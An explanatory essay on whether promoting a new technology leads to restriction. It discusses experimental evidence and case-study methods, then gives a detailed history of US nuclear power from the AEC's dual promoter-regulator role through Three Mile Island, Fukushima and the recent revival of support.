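# When Promoting a New Technology Brings Restriction: Nuclear Power, Cryonics, GM Food, Stem Cells and AI

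## The question and how a case can answer it

People who develop a new technology usually need money, permission and users before it has proved much, and they seek these largely by describing the future. This often works, but sometimes a ban or years of public hostility follow, and critics then say that the promoters caused this by claiming too much. Critics have said this of nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food, research on embryonic stem cells (cells from early human embryos that can turn into any tissue of the body) and cryonics, the practice of preserving dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar charge, as do campaigners who warn about AI's dangers.

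The charge is hard to judge because promotion can increase either support or opposition. *Trusting but forgetting impressive science*, by Pfänder and Rouilhan, reports two experiments with 696 people in the UK. Reading about impressive findings made people think the scientists more competent and their discipline more trustworthy, and this good impression lasted even after they had forgotten the findings. That evidence favours leading with the most striking claim available, but such a claim can also alarm people, disappoint them later, or antagonise those who think it false. Those reactions may never grow strong enough to change the law.

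### Promotion, backlash and four different outcomes

Promotion means public claims by a technology's developers, investors or believers that aim to win support, money or users. These claims may be true. Overpromising is promotion that promises larger, sooner or more certain benefits than the evidence supports. A restrictive backlash is organised opposition or a turn in opinion that leads to bans, moratoria, funding limits, stricter rules or professional exclusion. A moratorium is a temporary halt to approvals, construction, research or sales, and a government can keep one in place for years without writing it into law.

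People who argue about backlash tend to conflate four outcomes: worse opinion, lost sales, legal restriction, and exclusion by other scientists. Each can occur without the others. Opinion may worsen while legislators do nothing. A small, committed group may win a ban that most voters never wanted. Sales can fall while opinion stays the same if a message makes people more aware of an attitude they already hold, so that they act on it more. This is called attitude activation. For example, a shopper with mild doubts about an ingredient may read an advertisement praising it, remember the doubts and start checking labels. Scientists can also exclude a group from their societies and journals while the public hardly knows the group exists. Sociologists call this boundary work, which means separating a field from people its members regard as outside real science.

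A change in trust may not change behaviour. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, a German study of COVID-19 vaccination, used real statements that scientists had made during the pandemic, some of which later proved mostly right and others wrong. In a pretest, people who read the wrong statements trusted science clearly less. The main experiment, with adults who had not yet been vaccinated, found no evidence that trust changed what people intended to do.

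### Six routes from promotion to restriction

Promotion could lead to restriction in at least six ways.

- Promises break, and people stop believing those who made them. In the early 1990s a British company expected to be testing animal organs in patients by 1996; years later its field was still struggling with immune rejection.
- Large claims advertise large dangers. Anyone who hears that a machine will soon do most human work may reasonably ask what happens to the humans.
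- Listeners distrust an interested speaker, as when a seed company vouches for the safety of its own seeds.
- Promoters dismiss concerns and so hand their opponents a grievance. Shoppers ask for a label, and the industry tells them that they do not understand genetics.
- Scientists in related fields take offence and keep the newcomers out. Luke Muehlhauser's study of how young fields grow treats cryonics as an instance.
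- The technology becomes attached to one party or moral camp. A candidate who campaigns on a therapy gives the other side's voters a reason to oppose it.

Scholars have tested some of these routes much better than others. In *Hype and Public Trust in Science*, Master and Resnik (2013) noted that many scholars say hype about biotechnology reduces public trust in science, but that little was known about whether it does. Experiments have since answered part of that question, mostly by testing the effects of broken promises.

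The clearest of them, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), asked 328 adults in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group heard that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The other heard a range of 50% to 70% and was told that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the figure was nearer 40%. Trust in the representative and willingness to have the vaccine fell in both groups, but they fell further among those who had heard the confident announcement, by a modest 0.34 standard deviations on each measure. Before that, trust and willingness had been equal in the two groups, so the confident announcement had brought no early benefit.

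This is decent evidence that overpromising has a downside, but it covers only the first step toward restriction. The announcement was imaginary, and the participants had no law to vote on. Batteux and colleagues also cite earlier work in which investors thought less of a forecaster whose overconfident forecast had failed, but didn't move their money. People may therefore blame the promoter of a product and still use it.

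Research in the sociology of expectations, a branch of science studies concerned with how promises about the future affect the present, has found something similar. Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) examines xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people, using interviews with researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives, along with public focus groups and older documents. Interviewees remembered when pig organs had seemed imminent, and some blamed commercial pressure and a few single-minded enthusiasts for the optimism. When the obstacles multiplied, the usual response was to leave, as researchers gradually did. The chair of a UK kidney patients' organisation reported that patients now believed stem cell research had overtaken animal organs. Disappointed people moved their hopes to the next promise, which is very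 different from demanding a ban.

Brown and Michael also suggest that overpromising persists because entrepreneurs gain at once from a rising share price, while the harm from failure comes later and falls mainly on investors, patients and policymakers. Their interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The interviews also rely on recollection, and Brown and Michael note that people tend to redefine their past expectations to fit how things turned out.

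*The hype effect* offers slight support for the route through danger. In this experiment, 622 people in the US each watched one of ten video segments about AI in self-driving cars or finance. Stronger hype made little direct difference to how credible viewers found scientists. Anxiety mattered more, with more anxious viewers rating every kind of source as less credible. This suggests that alarm can damage credibility in a way that exaggeration alone does not. The experiment has little bearing on disappointment, because a single video leaves no time for a promise to fail.

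Promotion may lead to restriction because the public distrusts speakers with a stake in the technology, but so far this explanation rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. *Public engagement and argumentation in science* lists three beliefs that would undermine public trust: that scientists are incompetent, that they ignore questions which matter to the public, and that many of them are after money or serve some other improper interest. Promotion by people with shares to sell encourages the third belief, whether or not their claims are sound.

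In *Hype in science communication*, Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre found that quantum physicists may feel coerced by hype and dislike it, yet take part and blame the academic system. This complicates the route from scientists' irritation to restriction. If physicists tolerate hype from one another, exaggeration alone probably does not get anyone expelled, and it may matter more whether the promoter already belongs to the field.

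### The deficit model

Dismissed concerns deserve separate treatment because promoters who dismiss them often believe in the deficit model, the theory that people oppose a technology because they lack facts and that information will win them over. A promoter who believes this will treat an objection about fairness, or about who decides, as a misunderstanding of the science, and will respond with more information. The National Academies' *New Report Recommends Research Agenda for Effective Science Communication* (2016) described the deficit model as both wrong and the most widely held view of what audiences need.

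"Wrong" is a little strong if it suggests that knowledge and attitudes are unrelated. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found a small positive correlation between knowledge of scientific facts and favourable attitudes to science. That correlation does not show whether teaching sceptics the facts would change their minds.

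A dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows an alternative. In 1976 Harvard and MIT biologists wanted to work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the mayor called a public hearing, and a local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. Scientists explained their plans and residents argued with them. The city's ordinance of February 1977 added a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections to the federal requirements, and Cambridge soon became a centre of the biotechnology industry. One university city proves little about the rest of the world, but in this case the residents got stricter rules and the scientists got to do their research, and neither side had to win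 the argument by calling the other ignorant.

### Four tests for a case

Nobody can rerun history without the advertisements, so a claim that promotion caused a restriction has to rest on evidence in the historical record. *Understanding Process Tracing*, by the political scientist David Collier (2011), describes tests for weighing such evidence, including the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. A smoking-gun test confirms an explanation that passes and only weakens one that fails. Collier adds that researchers should not apply these categories rigidly. Four questions of this sort can help test whether promotion caused a restriction.

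Promotion can only have caused a restriction if it came first, so the order of events is a hoop test. If a law is older than the claims made for the technology, the claims did not cause it, though they may have helped keep it in force. Passing the test is only weak evidence that promotion caused the restriction, because nearly every technology has had enthusiasts from the start.

Countries often differ in how heavily a technology is promoted, so we can compare them to see whether more promotion went with more restriction. If they restrict the technology equally, promotion looks less important. The comparison can mislead, because countries differ in many other ways and because companies may advertise most where they already expect resistance, in which case the resistance would have caused the promotion.

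One test is whether opponents and lawmakers cited the promotion. If a legislator quotes a failed promise and then votes for a moratorium, that is strong evidence that the promotion contributed to the restriction. But people cite whatever persuades, so private letters and minutes are usually better evidence than speeches. People can also misjudge their own reasons. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Many complained that key information was missing. They may well be right, but they were already hesitant, and the survey cannot show how they would have felt if officials had been franker.

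A rival explanation may account for a restriction just as well as promotion does. A rival explanation is another cause, such as an accident or a prior moral conflict, that would have produced the restriction without the promotion. One that is easy to overlook is the kind of risk the technology poses. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that societies manage risks with less conflict when they already understand how the harm comes about, even if the technology is new. Conflict grows when the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, when the harm depends on how people and governments respond, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. A technology with any of these features could face a bitter regulatory fight however modestly its developers spoke.

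Rival explanations can both be true, a point Collier discusses in a 2019 addendum that draws on work by Sherry Zaks. For example, an accident might do more political damage to an industry that had called accidents impossible than to one that had publicly planned for them. Promotion would then have contributed to the restriction but would not have been enough to cause it on its own.

### Selection on the outcome

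Even a case that passes all four tests does not show how often promotion leads to restriction. The histories people cite are famous because a restriction followed. Studying only technologies that met a backlash selects on the outcome, because it leaves out technologies whose developers promoted them just as loudly without provoking a backlash. An invented set of eight technologies shows the problem.

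| Technology | Promotion | Accident or prior moral conflict | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loud | Yes | Yes |
| B | Loud | Yes | Yes |
| C | Loud | No | Yes |
| D | Modest | Yes | Yes |
| E | Loud | No | No |
| F | Loud | No | No |
| G | Loud | Yes | No |
| H | Modest | No | No |

In this table, loud promotion makes no difference to whether a technology is restricted. Three of the six loudly promoted technologies met a restriction, as did one of the two modestly promoted ones, so the rate is 50% in both groups. Accidents and moral conflicts do make a difference, since restriction followed in three of the four cases that had one (75%) and in one of the four that didn't (25%). A historian of backlash who studied only the restricted technologies, A to D, would notice that three of the four had loud promoters and conclude that loudness is dangerous, without seeing that three of the four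 unrestricted technologies had loud promoters too.

If the promoters of E and F had spoken modestly, three of the four loudly promoted technologies would have been restricted (75%), compared with one of the four modestly promoted ones (25%), and the historian's suspicion would look sound. Rows A to D are the same in both versions, so nobody could tell which version is true by studying those four rows, however closely.

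Real research has made this mistake. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined a belief among development scholars that suppressing organised labour helps a poor country to grow. They had based it mostly on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which grew fast and kept their unions weak. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the wider sample it accounted for only 7%, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly. She added that so simple a test could not disprove the belief, because the link might reappear after controlling for other causes.

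The remedy is to look for technologies with loud promoters and no ban, which requires deciding what counts as a fair comparison. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, observes that disputes over bias often depend on that decision. The polygraph is a more useful comparison for nuclear reactors than a new kitchen appliance is, because its promoters made grand claims, it could do real harm, and it had scientific critics. Newspapers renamed it the "lie detector" in the 1920s, and *Issues in Science and Technology* argues that stories of seemingly miraculous powers can help a flawed technology escape oversight. American courts largely excluded the polygraph, but a 1983 government report estimated that employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year to screen people for jobs.

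## Nuclear power: a government that promoted and regulated the same industry

For twenty years a single federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both urged American companies to build nuclear reactors and judged whether the reactors were safe. By the late 1970s utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, states had begun to ban new ones, and public support was falling. Critics blame the promoters, and the record partly supports them. But the extravagant predictions that people still quote probably did less harm than what officials did to keep the programme on schedule.

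### Atoms for Peace and the 1954 Act

Enthusiasm for atomic energy began before anyone had a power reactor to sell. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes press predictions from 1945 of atomic cars, home power plants and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep the wearer cool in summer. Walker and Wellock wrote as historians for the agency that now regulates American reactors, so they had some reason to be kind to its predecessor, but their account is often harsh.

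Congress kept atomic technology under a near-total government monopoly until 1954, when it loosened control mainly because of the Cold War. Nobody expected an electricity shortage soon. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen explosion, President Eisenhower described the horror of nuclear war and then offered peaceful atomic energy as a benefit to all mankind. Officials also feared that countries short of power would drift toward the Soviet Union if it mastered civilian reactors first.

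The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for making weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. The last two responsibilities conflict whenever a safety question would take a long time to answer. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, said he feared the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

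A dispute near Detroit soon showed how the AEC would handle the conflict. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that makes more fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts told it privately that they lacked the information to say the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, then let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, though the commissioners had not yet ruled on the permit. They approved it by three votes to one. One commissioner in the majority admitted that they would ordinarily satisfy themselves about safety before issuing a permit, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered Congress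 a copy only if it kept the report secret.

Congressman Chet Holifield, who supported building reactors, called Strauss's behaviour "reckless and arrogant." That same year Holifield had sponsored a bill ordering the government to build six reactors, and his congressional committee kept pressing the AEC to go faster. The committee's staff considered splitting the AEC in two but advised against it, mainly because there were too few qualified people to staff a separate regulator. Congress kept the AEC whole but in 1957 required public hearings on every reactor application and publication of the experts' reports. The same law insured reactor owners against the cost of an accident.

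The main complaint about the government's double role was that the promoter was overruling the safety experts. People who wanted more nuclear power made this complaint within two years of the Act.

### "Too cheap to meter"

Strauss is better known for telling a meeting of science writers in 1954 that their children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter." He also predicted the end of famine, safe high-speed travel and much longer lives. Critics of nuclear power have quoted the phrase ever since as the typical broken promise.

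In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the defenders' claim that Strauss was thinking of fusion, which the AEC was then studying in secret. Staff suggestions for the speech all concerned fission, the splitting of atoms that powers every commercial reactor, or its by-products. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles," meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction. When he did speak publicly about fusion, in August 1955, he called it a very distant prospect.

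Strauss also told the science writers that a government body should not make predictions and that his were personal. The power industry was still annoyed. The president of a Cleveland utility called the idea a myth, because fuel accounts for only a small part of a customer's bill, and the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion. Utilities knew that reactors would cost far more to build than coal plants. Participants at a 1957 management symposium concluded that quick profits were unlikely for a decade.

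The phrase, then, is a weak explanation for the later restrictions. People with money at stake discounted it immediately, and a former commissioner recalled that nobody took it very seriously. But it became a lasting embarrassment, and in 2003 the chairman of the industry's trade association complained that it had plagued nuclear power since the early days.

### The bandwagon market

The manufacturers' promise to utilities about price did more to shape the industry. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, ready to run, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to start a market. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told President Johnson that the contract was an "economic breakthrough." Westinghouse matched the offer, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped making such offers.

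Selling reactors below cost worked at first. Utilities bought four in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up 49% of all the generating capacity they ordered. Other factors helped too, including worries about air pollution from coal, which Seaborg encouraged by saying that nuclear power looked like "Mr. Clean" in comparison. But buyers could learn very little from a below-cost price about what the next plant would cost. The new orders were also for much larger reactors, many of them 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when nobody had run a commercial reactor much above 200.

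The AEC could not keep up with its regulatory caseload. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about half while the number of cases grew by about 600%, leaving each employee with between four and five times as much work. Its forecasts for nuclear power remained optimistic. In 1962 it had said that reactors might supply up to half of the country's electricity by 2000. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites the 1973 projection of 55.8%, which was lower than earlier ones. Nuclear power's share has been about 20% since the late 1980s.

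### The cooling tests

Larger reactors revived a problem the AEC thought it had solved. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, because the used fuel is still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core quickly or the fuel will melt. Engineers trusted the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, to hold whatever came out of a small reactor. In 1967 a task force concluded that molten fuel from a large one might get through the shell. Public safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at anything near full size.

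The AEC had planned such tests but had moved money from them to its favourite project, the fast breeder. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran small preliminary experiments with an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break that had drained the model. The experiments showed that engineers' methods for predicting what would happen were unreliable, but not that real systems would fail, since a real core was twelve feet long and differed in other ways.

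The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. According to Walker and Wellock, it was under pressure to speed up licensing, and Seaborg was winning President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. In June 1971 it issued interim safety rules, hoping to close the matter. News of the tests got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to protest the misuse of technology, attacked the rules as vague, and opponents called for a moratorium on licences and the closure of the 11 operating plants. Hearings on emergency cooling began in early 1972, took up 135 days and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Some of the AEC's own experts testified against its position.

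The final rules differed from the interim ones in small but important ways. The technical problem had been manageable, and an agency with no programme to protect could have said so in 1971 and taken the time to study it. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's haste made it easier to believe the charge that it was too eager to promote reactors to attend to safety. This episode is the best evidence in the American case that promotion did damage, because the agency's own records show the motive, then the concealment, then the public reaction.

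The AEC was also in a dispute over warm water discharged by power plants, which harmed fish. It said it had no legal power to act, and it opposed getting that power unless coal plants faced the same rules, because cooling equipment would put reactors at a disadvantage. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act." In 1970 the AEC had announced that it would bury radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, without a thorough study of the geology. The state geologist objected and turned out to be right, and the plan collapsed in 1972.

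By then the AEC got little credit even for good decisions. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory it funded, estimated that if every American received the permitted dose of radiation, there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Most radiation specialists thought these estimates were far too high, and plants typically released only a few percent of what the rules allowed. The AEC still proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits. After a radiation expert from a government laboratory debated an AEC critic, a student who had listened said of the expert, "We can't believe him. He works for the government."

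Some of that distrust came from the Vietnam War, which had damaged faith in government and science generally. Even an agency with a spotless record would have struggled to win public trust in 1971. But the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator gave people a specific reason to doubt what it said about reactor safety, and frank statements alone could not remove that reason.

### The split of 1974 and the Rasmussen report

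James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in 1971, tried to change course. He told an industry audience not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles." Critics still compared it to a fox guarding the henhouse, and in 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency took over research and development.

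The law that split the AEC restricted nothing, so it does not count as a backlash against promotion. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon had asked Congress for a separate agency partly to speed up licensing, and some in the industry also wanted the split. Opponents had begun to turn from federal officials to states and localities, often with success, Wellock said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022). In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Wisconsin passed a similar law in 1983. These state laws are the nearest thing in American nuclear history to an outright ban, and they were based on the problem of waste disposal, which the AEC had rushed to solve in Kansas.

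Wellock also wrote that officials in the 1950s and 1960s asked the public to trust experts, through education campaigns that stressed safety, but after about 1970 asked them to trust numerical estimates of risk. These estimates came mainly from the Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC commissioned in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back through every combination of failures that could produce it, and estimated the chance of each combination. The final report, published in October 1975, concluded that reactors posed a very small risk compared with fires, dam failures, air crashes and hurricanes.

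Critics replied that the team had missed many routes to a serious accident. As a hypothetical example, if each of two pumps fails once in a thousand demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if there is also a one in ten thousand chance that a fire destroys the cables to both pumps, a study that left out the fire would understate the risk about a hundredfold and still look precise. In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation while checking for air leaks with a candle. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

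Other critics said that the report's data did not support the comparisons in its executive summary, the part journalists and politicians could read. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979, ten weeks before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

### Three Mile Island in the polls and the press

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water poured out. The instrument readings were confusing, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, which had started as designed. About half of the core melted. The containment building held and very little radiation escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no rise in cancer attributable to the accident. But about 144,000 people left the area while officials disagreed in public about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode.

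The AEC and the NRC had called such an accident so unlikely that most listeners could easily have thought it was impossible, though neither agency had ever said so.

After the Three Mile Island accident, public opinion moved sharply against new reactors, then partway back. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review in the magazine Resources, compared more than forty polls taken in the months after the accident. The pollster Harris had asked since 1975 whether people favoured building more nuclear plants.

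| When Harris asked | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after it | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

The autumn dip followed the presidential commission's report on the accident. By January supporters still outnumbered opponents, but their lead was about half what it had been before the accident, and the share of people opposed to new plants had grown by seven percentage points.

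Some of the decline in support came before the accident at Three Mile Island. Supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in the mid-1970s, but by only two to one in October 1978. That month Harris also found for the first time a clear majority, 56% to 35%, against a nuclear plant in their own community, and a poll soon after the accident found almost no change on that question. The share of people who called reactors very or somewhat safe did not fall immediately after the accident either. It was 64% in October 1978 and 67% in the week after the accident. The controversies of the early 1970s might explain the earlier decline, but so might the rising cost of the plants, and the polls do not show which.

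All of these figures depend on how the questions were worded. Across twelve questions that mentioned safety, opposition to new plants varied by 40 percentage points depending on the amount of reassurance in the wording.

The explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union had a greater effect on American opinion. In May 1986 a poll found 78% of Americans opposed to building more reactors, although American reactors had an entirely different design. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) reports that opposition rose after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that each time opinion returned to general ambivalence after some years.

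In a 1989 study, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani examined how television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns had presented nuclear power since 1945. They sorted the coverage into "packages," each built around one central idea. Through the 1950s and 1960s, a "progress" package had almost no competition. When the breeder reactor near Detroit, which Strauss had been eager to see built, partly melted in 1966, the national press paid little attention. Rival packages appeared during the 1970s. In the "public accountability" package, companies and officials hid the dangers for their own ends, and in the "runaway" package, people had created something they could not control. As Big Think's *Going Nuclear* recounts, these two dominated the coverage of Three Mile Island, and *Time* ran a picture of the plant over the words "Nuclear Nightmare."

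By 1979, reporters had a ready-made story about officials who could not be trusted, and the AEC had supplied much of the material for it. Past promotion can thus add to the damage an accident does to public trust. The comparison with 1966 is imperfect, since nobody evacuated Detroit. Gamson and Modigliani also treated media coverage and public opinion as developing side by side, without claiming that one drove the other. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that adapted their method, found four packages in opponents' rhetoric over 34 years. It labels two of them "Mirage," which suggests that unkept promises were a regular theme.

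### Money, demand and the bomb

Public opposition did not cause the collapse in reactor orders, at least not directly. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, when Harris still found large majorities in favour of nuclear power. They placed their last orders of the century in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

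Slower growth in demand explains much of this. In the 1960s the country's electricity use grew about 7% a year, doubling every ten years. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to between 2% and 3% a year. At 2.5% a year, demand rises by 28% in a decade, so a utility that had planned to double its capacity had ordered far more than it could use. Utilities shelved some coal plants for the same reason.

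Costs rose as well. Lanouette's *Nuclear Power in America* reports that the Shoreham plant in New York took 12 years and $4.2 billion, and Diablo Canyon in California took 17 years and $5.6 billion. In Washington state, the estimate for five reactors rose from $4 billion to $23 billion in less than a decade. Interest made delays much more expensive. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion in equal yearly instalments and pays nothing back until its plant opens.

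| Construction time | Debt at 6% interest | Debt at 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.16 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 12 years | $1.41 billion | $2.01 billion |

Six extra years add about $240 million at the lower rate and about $660 million at the higher one, even if the plant uses no more steel or concrete. In 1980 American banks were charging their best customers more than 20% interest. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), written for Congress, predicted that utility executives would base their decisions about new reactors on uncertainty about demand, returns and construction costs.

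Promotion may still be partly to blame. AI Impacts argues that regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were unprofitable. If distrust of the AEC led to stricter rules and longer hearings, some of the cost was a result of the backlash, and the table shows how expensive a delay could become. This argument is stronger for the years after Three Mile Island, when the NRC stopped issuing operating licences until 1980 and then imposed many new requirements. It is weaker for 1975, because regulators didn't cause the slower growth in demand or the higher interest rates. Part of the apparent overrun also came from the promoters' low estimates. Manufacturers had advertised a price below cost, and official studies kept underestimating construction costs until late in the 1970s. Utilities that believed these figures ordered too many plants, in sizes nobody had built before.

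Fear of the bomb is an older cause than any of these. In the late 1950s, radioactive fallout from weapons tests became front-page news, and people learned that scientists disagreed about the harm done by small doses. The first widespread protests against power plants followed, and in 1963 and 1964 they helped stop one plant in the middle of New York City and another near the San Andreas fault. The historian Spencer Weart told the National Academies workshop that the fear goes back further, to popular stories about radium and mad scientists. He added that the government promoted the peaceful atom in the 1950s partly to counter the existing dread of nuclear weapons, and that its secretive, "Father knows best" manner backfired.

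In a recent experiment, researchers asked 1,226 Americans to design an electricity supply for 2050 that would halve greenhouse gas emissions. All of them received the same facts about the risks and performance of six energy sources, but only some were told the sources' names. According to the National Academies report, people who didn't know the names chose nuclear power for about 26% of the supply, compared with about 19% among those who did. The seven-point difference measures the effect of the label, though nobody can say how much of it comes from Hiroshima, Chernobyl or the AEC.

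### Japan and France

In Japan, the promoters' assurances may have helped cause a nuclear accident. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission, which in 2012 called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the AEC had held both roles in the United States.

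The Japanese speak of a "safety myth," the belief that a severe accident could not happen in their country. The myth discouraged safety improvements. Once a company has told the towns around a plant that the plant is completely safe, adding safety equipment looks like an admission that it was not. The new equipment may also alarm the neighbours, help people who are suing to close the plant, and force a shutdown while engineers install it. The commission found that regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the site, and had not acted. It also found that regulators had failed to pass on protective measures the United States adopted after the September 11 attacks, which might have prevented the accident. TEPCO admitted in 2012 that it had feared the effect of new safety measures on local opinion and on lawsuits.

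If the commission was right, years of reassurance had made the plant less able to survive a tsunami. Promotion would then be partly responsible for the shutdown that had taken every Japanese reactor offline by spring 2012, which makes it harder to separate the effects of promotion from those of accidents.

France did much the same, with a different result. Its government responded to the 1973 oil crisis with a huge reactor programme, promoted it as the way to energy independence, and for decades kept the safety inspectors inside the ministry of industry. It kept building reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and they came to supply about three quarters of the country's electricity. According to the National Academies report, worry about energy security produced strong public support, which has weakened in the past two decades. Promoting and regulating the same industry therefore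 does not by itself lead to restriction. France had little oil or gas of its own, a single state-owned utility that built to standard designs, and few points at which a court or local government could halt a plant. The public's calm may have reflected both trust and the lack of an effective way to object.

### The recovery

American support for nuclear energy has risen a great deal since 2016, the only year in which Gallup found a majority against it. Gallup found 57% in favour when it first asked in 1994, and a high of 62% in 2010. By March 2025 support was back at 61%, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*. The Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* shows that about six in ten adults favoured more plants in 2025, up from 43% in 2020.

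The newest polls show the same pattern. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since Gallup first asked in 2013. But 53% still opposed a plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found 77% in favour of nuclear energy, equal to the firm's record. Bisconti has long polled for the nuclear industry, and industry surveys usually show more support than others do, so the trend deserves more weight than the level of support.

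Companies and governments are again promoting reactors heavily, but Bisconti's own results give only mixed support to the idea that promotion increases public support. One survey showed people eight favourable statements about nuclear energy. They rated all eight well, but the share strongly in favour rose only from 30% to 33%. A year earlier, a single graph showing that reactors run at full power more of the time than other clean sources had raised that share from 29% to 44%. This large rise is evidence that facts can persuade, but the survey asked again immediately after showing the graph, so it did not measure whether the change lasted. Bisconti suspects that the statements did worse partly because some of them concerned safety and so reminded people of danger.

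Need fits the pattern somewhat better. Of those who called energy a very serious problem, 44% strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. People also felt less well informed in 2026 than in 2025 but were more favourable, so a successful education campaign is an unlikely explanation. In Gallup's longer series, support tends to rise when oil is expensive and fall when it is cheap, though the American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* quotes Gallup as tying the latest rise to nuclear power's low emissions. Whether people see nuclear power as needed also depends partly on persuasion. A dissertation by Ainsworth (2026) traces how public discussion recast it from a catastrophic hazard into a necessary part of cutting carbon emissions. The simplest explanation may be that American reactors have gone more than four decades without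 another meltdown. Wellock told the National Academies workshop that airlines had regained public trust only through long stretches without major accidents.

Promotion seems to have done more to change the law. Wisconsin repealed its moratorium in 2016, the year Gallup found that most Americans opposed nuclear energy. Industry representatives and their political allies presented the repeal as progress for the state, and journalists, who considered it minor, mostly repeated what they said. Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia later dropped their bans, and Illinois lifted its own in stages, beginning with small reactors. Lawmakers could do this because few voters felt strongly. In Bisconti's survey, most people were only somewhat in favour or somewhat opposed.

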